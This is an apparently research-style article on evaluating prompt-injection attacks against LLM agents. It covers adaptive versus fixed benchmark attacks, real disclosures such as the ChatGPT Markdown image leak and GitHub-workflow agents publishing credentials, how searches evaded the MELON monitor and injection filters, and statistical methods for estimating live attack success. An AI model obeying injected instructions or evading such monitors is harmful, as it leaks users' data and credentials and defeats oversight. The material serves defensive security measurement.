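A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks usually reports their average success rate, but an attacker needs only the best one. Suppose nine of a benchmark's ten attacks never work on a certain agent and the tenth works 80% of the time. The benchmark's ASR is 8%, but an attacker who tries all ten will find the one that works and succeed 80% of the time from then on.

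An attacker can write new attacks for a particular target, while a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated because developers can train their models to resist published attacks without making them resistant to new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because human participants keep adapting their attacks.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows that new attacks can succeed far more often than existing ones. It reports results from the joint exercise with CAISI's British counterpart, for which CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, extended AgentDojo. The two institutes tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models. The strongest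 of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The institutes then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace and tested them on the remaining tasks, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The 11% was already the rate for the strongest existing attack, so the increase comes from the new attacks. The teams developed these only in AgentDojo's workspace environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three environments. All four environments are simulated, so this isn't evidence that the attacks transfer to real tools. In a separate test of five attacker goals, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That increase reflects repeated attempts rather than better attacks.

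In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful content from a model. In their automated attacks, a program proposes attack texts, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising texts to produce the next batch. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

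The table shows the AgentDojo results that include success rates for both fixed and adaptive attacks. The first row is from CAISI's test, and the others are from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

| Target | ASR with existing attacks | ASR with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no added defence | 11% | 81% |
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
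| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Both columns use the same simulated environment. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate stayed below 10% even on AgentDyn's harder tasks, but adaptive attacks raise it to 96% on AgentDojo. Even if the simulated tools match the real ones perfectly, a low attack success rate in a simulator may therefore not carry over to a deployed system that faces a more determined attacker.

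Adaptive attacks often succeed by avoiding whatever the defence looks for. Prompt sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so the automated search produced attacks that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The search produced attacks that took effect only in the first run, and they succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers included a description of MELON in the search, it produced attacks that told the agent to ignore the attacker's instructions while summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

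Filters that scan text for injections did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This 100% is compatible with the low rates in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, because a case counted as broken if any participant broke it, whereas Gray Swan's rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded.

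These high rates describe what an attacker can achieve with plenty of time, computing power and feedback. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight budget, and when they attacked filters, their search used the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone attacking a commercial product usually wouldn't have that score, and the vendor might close their account after a few hundred suspicious requests. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the way success was scored, but that check doesn't show whether a real mailbox or bank would have carried out the actions.

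### The Markdown image leak in ChatGPT

Reports about products show that an attack's success can depend heavily on software outside the model. One of the earliest concerned Markdown, the notation ChatGPT uses to format its answers, which can make the chat window load an image from a web address. An attacker who gets an injection into the conversation can make the model write an image address that contains a summary of what the user has said. The chat window then requests the image automatically, which sends the summary to the attacker's server.

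Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, credits Roman Samoilenko with this attack. In Samoilenko's version, a website adds hidden instructions to any text that the user copies, and the user unknowingly pastes them into ChatGPT. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, independently found the same flaw a few days later. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* demonstrates the flaw by leaking text from earlier in a conversation, and explains that the instructions could arrive through a plugin that reads web pages, without the user pasting anything.

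Rehberger reported the ChatGPT data leak flaw to OpenAI in early April 2023. Eight months later, he demonstrated it live on a consenting user, and his server received details of that person's conversation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI released a partial fix the next day. These demonstrations show that the leak worked on ChatGPT itself, but not how often an injection would have succeeded or whether criminals exploited the flaw.

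Whether the attack leaked data depended on how the chat window handled images. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that Microsoft fixed it in June 2023, apparently by loading images only from a few of its own addresses. Amazon stopped its assistant from producing links at all, according to Willison. Restricting image addresses can stop the leak even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

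A simulator could miss this attack or count it as a success when it would fail in the deployed product. The model never calls a tool to send the data, so a test that checks only tool calls would record no attack. A test that searches the model's answer for an image address containing private data would detect the attack, but would still count it as a success after the vendor had blocked such images.

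### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Two more recent reports concern agents that work on GitHub projects. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes an attack on the workflow that sorted incoming issues for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The workflow inserted the text of each issue into the agent's prompt and gave the agent several access credentials and a command for editing issues. Daelman's team at Aikido Security wrote an issue containing text disguised as an addition to the project's instruction file, and the agent copied its credentials into the public text of the issue.

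Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the project with test credentials. The test showed that the model obeyed the injection and that the workflow's tools could publish the credentials. Google patched the flaw within four days of the report, which suggests that it considered the danger real. Aikido calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind, and CyberScoop attributes that claim to the company.

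The evidence for other agents is weaker. Daelman says Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference are open to the same pattern, but describes no complete attack on any of them. By default, the Claude and Codex workflows don't run for people without permission to change the project. An outsider can attack them only if the owner has switched off this protection and, for Codex, a second safety setting is also wrong. Daelman writes that with the protection off, Claude's workflow would "almost always" leak a privileged token, but he doesn't give the number of trials. He also reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, without naming them, and acknowledges that only some of the workflows have a confirmed attack route. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for such flaws.

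Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, developed Comment and Control, an attack that uses instructions hidden in pull-request titles, issues and comments. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. This goes further than PromptPwnd's claims about several vendors because Guan reports a working attack on each product, but these results don't show how often the attack succeeds.

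Digital Today reports that a pull-request title could make Claude's security reviewer run commands and extract credentials, which then appeared in its security report or in the workflow's log. The agent published the credentials through a channel it was supposed to use, without needing to connect to an outside server, so a network rule that blocks unknown addresses wouldn't have stopped the leak.

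Whether secrets are exposed also depends on what triggers the workflow. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a news account of the attack, notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of a project. Under that default, the same pull request title could still manipulate the agent, but the agent wouldn't have the project's secrets to leak. Operators therefore need to check their workflow's trigger and credentials before concluding from either report that it is exposed.

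### Whether disclosures should come before benchmarks

GitInject argues that cases like these should change how researchers study agent security. It says benchmarks such as AgentDojo and ToolEmu are useful for comparing models, but that their ASRs give little information about the security of a whole software system. It argues that researchers should prioritize reproducible vulnerability reports.

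The developers argue that an attack on a GitHub workflow succeeds only if it meets four conditions. The attacker must be able to start the workflow, the attacker's text must reach the model, the model must obey it, and the agent must have enough access to do serious harm. Most benchmarks test mainly whether the model obeys, but the developers contend that most reported attacks fail in practice because of the other conditions. When they replicated published attacks, they found that most workflows don't start automatically for outsiders, that a model provider quickly detects and blocks leaked OpenAI keys, and that GitHub's standard token is short-lived and works only for a single project.

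They give several examples of overstated reports. PromptPwnd names four targets, but they count only one as demonstrated. In another case, an outsider's issue made an agent publish the contents of a private repository, but only because the owner had given the agent access to every repository in the organisation. A third team analysed workflow files and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, but did not attack any live project.

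The developers also argue that simulators miss attacks that work in deployed systems. No benchmark in 2023 could have revealed the Markdown image leak, because none included a chat window that loads images. They say simulators would also have missed the access token they found on GitHub's runner.

They therefore want every report to name the exact model, harness and versions, and to specify who can start the workflow, what the agent reads and which credentials it holds. Each report should also describe the sandbox and network rules, the attack text and its observed effect. It should include failed attempts and what stopped them, since a simulator may lack that safeguard.

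The proposal would make individual reports much easier to check. PromptPwnd's claims about Claude and Codex, for instance, would have needed a working attack and the settings that allowed it. The proposal also suits the developers' own work, because their tool, GitInject, produces such reports.

The main objection to relying on disclosures is that a disclosure proves an attack is possible without measuring how often it works. Researchers publish successful attacks, and vendors' bounty programmes pay for them. Suppose one team breaks a product on its second attempt and another breaks a different product on its thousandth. If both publish only the successful run, the products look equally vulnerable. Reporting the failed attempts would correct this, but the published record would still omit products that researchers attacked without success and never wrote about.

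The developers' claim that most reported attacks fail has a similar weakness. They support it with examples and general observations rather than a count of how many published attacks they tried and how many failed. They may well be right about GitHub, where the default settings exclude outsiders from many workflows, but anyone can send a message to an agent that reads email.

Disclosures also stop being useful for comparing models once a vendor fixes the flaw. After Google changed its workflow, nobody could use the original attack on the current version to test whether a newer Gemini model is more resistant. With a benchmark or a saved copy of the old workflow, researchers can repeat the same test on each new model.

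Researchers could measure attack success rates on live systems if they chose the targets and attacks in advance and published every result. GitInject's experiments partly do this, since they report failures as well as successes. But GitInject chose its own workflows and settings, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of GitHub projects is vulnerable. For that, researchers would need a random sample of projects that use such agents, and the owners' permission to attack copies with the same settings.

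## Estimating a deployed system's success rate from emulator results

Few operators can run hundreds of attacks on an agent that people depend on, but many could run 50 on a live copy of it. Without live runs, an operator can still make a rough estimate by listing what has to happen for an attack to succeed and combining the emulator's result with what they know about their own system. Even a few live runs improve the estimate because they show how far off the emulator is.

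### From the attacker's text to a real effect

An attack succeeds on a deployed system if the attacker's text reaches the agent, the model follows it, and the resulting action takes effect. Let r be the share of attacks that reach the agent, f the share of those that the model follows, and e the share of followed attacks whose action takes effect. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

p = r × f × e.

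Suppose an attacker sends emails telling an agent to forward an inbox summary to an outside address. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Rate | How the operator could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the poisoned email (r) | 40% | Send harmless marked emails to the real mailbox and log which ones the agent opens |
| Having read it, the model tries to send the summary (f) | 30% | Run the attacks in an emulator |
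| The mail service delivers the summary (e) | 50% | Make the same calls by hand with the agent's permissions |

The result is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%, a fifth of the emulator's 30%.

An emulator mainly provides evidence about f. Testers usually place the attacker's text in something the agent is certain to receive, which makes r 100% by design, and the emulator's value of e is for an invented mail service.

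If the simulated agent chooses its own tools, its ASR may already be lower because it never read the attacker's text in some runs. Multiplying that ASR by r would adjust for those runs twice. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, separated reading the text from following it for a GPT-4o-mini agent. Each of the 20 tasks normally took three tool calls. The ASR was 60% when the attacker's text was in the first tool's output and 20% when it was in the second's.

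Most of this drop came from runs that ended early. With the text in the second output, the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks before receiving it. Among the runs in which it received the text, it obeyed in 12 of 18 (67%) with the first placement and 4 of 7 (57%) with the second. These samples are very small, and Rashidi inferred from the number of steps whether the agent had received the text, which can be wrong if the agent calls tools out of order.

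### Why each rate must depend on the step before

It is easy to multiply the wrong rates, and the resulting error can be large. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a public competition in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send a message, while the assistant's defences tried to detect the attacks. The organisers recorded whether the model called the mail tool even when a defence had detected the email.

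*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) breaks down the 461,640 submissions by stage. The assistant retrieved 98% of the emails, 50% escaped detection, and 10% led to a call to the mail tool. Multiplying these figures gives about 5%, but only 1.7% of the emails passed all three stages.

The product is too high because the emails that escaped detection were less effective. The model called the tool for about 17% of the retrieved emails that the defences detected, but for only 3.5% of those they missed (calculated from the published shares). More forceful emails are presumably easier to detect. Of the calls that followed an undetected email, 42% had the right address and content, so 0.72% of all submissions fully succeeded.

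An operator can make the same mistake when adding an input filter to an agent. Suppose the filter misses half of all attacks and the emulator, which has no filter, gives an f of 30%. Multiplying the two is correct only if the attacks the filter misses succeed in the emulator as often as the ones it catches. The operator should instead run the emulated batch through the filter and calculate f from the attacks that remain.

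Uncertainty about r and e can also matter more than the emulator's sampling error. In the email example, if r is between 20% and 60% and e is between 30% and 70%, p could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. More emulated runs wouldn't narrow this range, which already assumes that f is exactly 30%.

In the related field of cyberattacks carried out by AI systems, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies estimated success rates for each phase of an attack that takes control of a network domain and gets 8.4%. Other evidence puts the overall rate at 60%, and the paper does not explain the sevenfold difference. A product of estimated rates is therefore best treated as a rough guide until live runs can test the whole chain.

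### Correcting the batch with live reruns

If the operator has a live test deployment, they can pick a random sample of the emulated cases and run them again there. The corrected ASR is

emulated ASR for the whole batch + average of (live result − emulated result) in the sample,

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If attacks in the sample succeed less often live than in the emulator, the correction lowers the estimate for the whole batch by the same number of percentage points.

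This is a form of double sampling, in which researchers take an easy measurement of many cases and a harder one of a few. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop the method for studies that combine a machine-learning model's predictions with a small set of reliable measurements. They note that, for an average, their formula is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. Here the emulated results serve as the predictions and the live results as the reliable measurements.

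Suppose 1,000 emulated runs have an ASR of 30%, and testers rerun 50 of them live, including 15 that the emulator recorded as successes. The table shows possible results with a fairly accurate emulator and with a poor one.

| | Accurate emulator | Poor emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both settings | 12 | 6 |
| Succeeds only in the emulator | 3 | 9 |
| Succeeds only live | 1 | 2 |
| Fails in both | 34 | 33 |
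| Average of live minus emulated | −4 points | −14 points |
| Corrected ASR | 26% | 16% |
| Standard error of the corrected ASR | 4.2 points | 6.5 points |
| Standard error from the 50 live runs alone | 6.2 points | 5.2 points |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the testers repeated the whole exercise. With n live reruns and N emulated runs, it is

√(s_d²/n + s_f²/N),

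where s_d² is the variance of the differences between live and emulated results, and s_f² is the variance of the emulated results. For the accurate emulator, one difference is +1, three are −1 and 46 are zero, so s_d² is 0.078. The emulated results have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.078/50 + 0.21/1,000), or 4.2 points. The formula treats the two sets of runs as separate, but the overlap between them changes these figures by only about 0.2 points at most.

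A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With the accurate emulator, it runs from 18% to 34%, compared with 14% to 38% for the live runs alone. With the poor emulator, it runs from 3% to 29%, compared with 6% to 26% for the live runs alone. The poor emulator adds noise, so the testers would have done better to use only the live runs.

In both cases, the corrected ASR equals the sample's live ASR because the sample and the batch contain the same proportion of emulated successes. If the sample had by chance contained 18 emulated successes, and 15 of its 50 attacks had worked live, its live ASR would be 30% but the corrected ASR would be 24%. The corrected figure is lower because it allows for the sample containing more than its share of attacks that work in the emulator.

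### How accurate the emulator has to be

The correction helps only if the differences between live and emulated results vary less than the live results do, by enough to cover the emulator's own sampling error. For the accurate emulator, the variance is 0.078 for the differences and 0.192 for the live results. For the poor emulator, the corresponding variances are 0.200 and 0.134, so the correction doesn't help.

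Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this with robots that pick up objects in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They combined 60 pairs of real and simulated trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated trials. When simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, the additional trials reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at about −0.05.

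The researchers also raised the correlation without extra real trials by averaging 20 simulated runs, from slightly different starting positions, for each real run. This helped because a single run depends partly on chance. Testers of LLM agents could similarly run each case several times in the emulator and use its success rate instead of a single result of 1 or 0.

A refinement protects against a poor emulator by giving it less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the emulator's contribution by a number λ, so the estimate becomes

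live ASR + λ × (emulated ASR for the batch − emulated ASR for the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the live runs. The best value depends on how closely live and emulated results agree. For the poor emulator, the best λ is about 0.33, which lowers the standard error from 6.5 points to 4.7, slightly below that of the live runs alone. For the accurate emulator, the best λ is about 0.73, and the standard error falls to 3.8 points. The testers have to estimate λ from only 50 reruns, so the real benefit may be smaller.

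Extra emulated runs add little precision once the batch is large. Increasing the accurate emulator's batch from 1,000 to 10,000 runs would reduce the standard error only from 4.2 to 4.0 points. The number of live reruns matters much more, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing that number when the number of predictions is fixed. With 1,000 emulated runs and the full correction, reaching a standard error of three points takes about 115 live reruns with the accurate emulator, compared with 215 live runs without an emulator. With the poor emulator, it takes about 290 live reruns, compared with 150 live runs without it.

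After using live runs to improve the emulator, testers also need new live runs to measure its errors. If they find that a real folder contains an access token, add a token to the emulator, and then compare it with the same live runs, the emulator will look more accurate than it is on new cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions don't make the method invalid, but predictions fitted to the same data produce intervals that are too narrow.

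### Rerunning cases that failed in the emulator

It may seem wasteful to rerun attacks that the emulator recorded as failures, since most of them will probably fail again. But the corrected ASR depends on both kinds of case. Let w be the emulated ASR, a the share of emulated successes that also succeed live, and c the share of emulated failures that succeed live, which is the false clearance risk. Then

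p = wa + (1 − w)c.

For the accurate emulator, the estimate is 0.3 × 12/15 + 0.7 × 1/35 = 24% + 2% = 26%. For the poor one, it is 12% + 4% = 16%. Testers who reran only the emulated successes would know a but not c, and would have to assume that c is zero.

Rerunning only the attacks that succeed in the emulator can miss most of the attacks that work on the deployed system. In the GitHub comparison, rerunning only AgentDojo's predicted successes would have given an estimated ASR of 4/69, or about 6%, when the real rate was 20%. INJECAGENT and ToolEmu predicted no successes, so testers using either one would have had nothing to rerun.

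According to *SimVerity*, Zhan and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real smart homes, ToolEmu's original validation tested whether the failures the emulator found could plausibly happen with real tools. This helps in judging false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous cases the emulator marks as safe.

Testers don't have to rerun the same fraction of emulated successes as of emulated failures. They could rerun 25 of each, chosen at random within each group, and put the live success rates for the two groups into the formula as a and c, respectively. Picking the cases that look most interesting would bias both rates.

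Even if all 35 emulated failures also failed live, the exact 95% interval for c would still extend to 10%, and the attacks the emulator missed could add up to seven points to the ASR. The standard error formula is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. If all 50 cases fail in both settings, the differences have no variance and the formula assigns the reruns no uncertainty, although 50 live failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

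### Why a correction may not hold on another harness

The poor emulator's correction of −14 points is specific to one emulator, one live system and one set of attacks. If most of it came from a mail server that refuses to send messages to outside addresses, an agent on a different harness without that rule might need no correction. Subtracting 14 points can also give an impossible result, since a batch with an emulated ASR of 10% would get −4%.

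Using the rates a and c avoids negative results, but these rates can change too. A new model may try a different tool after an error, or a new harness may present email text to the model as if the user had written it. The rate c will also be higher in a batch with many attacks that depend on files missing from the emulator. Zhan and colleagues say their own measurements apply only to the exact setup that produced them.

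A relationship learned in the first phase of the *LLMail-Inject* competition mostly did not hold in the second. Hashmi, Patel and Yin trained a classifier to predict from an email's text whether the assistant would call the mail tool. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed positives and false alarms, was 0.53 on emails held out at random. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score was 0.08.

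Between the two phases, the organisers had strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and participants had written new attacks. Successful tool calls were also rarer in the second phase, which tends to lower F1. Even with the best threshold for the second phase, the classifier reached an F1 of only 0.14.

The correction also covers only the steps the live runs include. If testers place every poisoned email where the agent is certain to read it, the corrected ASR still has to be multiplied by r. If the live copy lacks the deployed system's spam filter or approval step, the result applies only to the copy.

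### Risk over repeated attempts

An attack success rate is a risk per attempt, but attackers can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the 6% from the email example, ten attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 95%. The value of p has to be the success rate for whatever n counts. The 6% allows for emails that the agent never opens, so n is the number of emails sent. If n counts only opened emails, p is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

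The formula also magnifies uncertainty about p. If no attack succeeds in 50 live runs, the true rate could still be 7%, and an attacker who tried 20 times would then have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are often not independent. On GitHub, five repeats of the same attack always had the same outcome, so repeating an attack unchanged might achieve nothing. The table compares three hypothetical situations in which a single attempt succeeds 6% of the time on average.

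| Attempts | All attempts independent | Half of deployments immune, the rest at 12% per attempt | Repeats always have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 6% |

When some deployments are more vulnerable than others, the formula overstates the average risk from repeated attempts. But shared weaknesses can make it much more likely that every agent obeys the attacker. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, an attacker sends one email to each, and each agent has a 6% chance of obeying. If the outcomes are independent, about six agents will obey, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If the agents share a harness and model and always respond identically, there is a 94% chance that none obeys and a 6% chance that all 100 do.

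Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error, because p rises as they learn. If an attacker starts with a 1% chance and gains one percentage point after each failure, they have a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The formula with a constant 1% gives less than 10%. How fast attackers learn depends on the feedback they get. Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants which stages each email had passed and didn't penalise failures, whereas someone attacking a real mailbox may learn only whether the message arrived.

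Defenders can also adapt. A vendor might block a sender after the first suspicious email, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. In *LLMail-Inject*, the share of submissions that fully succeeded fell from 0.81% in the first phase to 0.34% in the second, although the tasks and participants had changed along with the defences. For persistent attackers, measuring how many attempts they need to succeed, within a stated budget, is more informative than extrapolating from a single-attempt rate.

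### What a report should state

Readers can use these methods only if a report gives enough detail about the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this well for a prompt injection test by Gray Swan. The test replayed 85 recorded agent runs from the point where the attacker's text arrived, and counted an attack as successful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal in one turn. The report names the harnesses and advises caution in comparing models, because the attacking program had trained against Claude models and replaying a run on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour.

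For robots, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends stating whether any paired real trials exist and how many. The same information is essential for attacks on LLM agents. A report of an attack success rate should include:

- the versions of the model and harness, with any limits on steps and the way the harness labels outside text
- the agent's accounts, credentials and permissions, and any filters or approval steps that were active
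- who or what wrote the tools, tasks and target commands, and whether anyone revised them after seeing results
- the baseline failure rate in each setting, and whether the ASR subtracts it
- the event that counts as a success, when the testers checked for it, and who or what made the judgement
- the number of failed attempts, including those that never reached the agent, and what stopped the others
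- the number of live reruns, how the testers chose them, and how many cases succeeded in both settings, in only one or in neither
- 95% intervals, with the number of separate tasks and attacks behind them, since five repeats of one task are not five independent tasks
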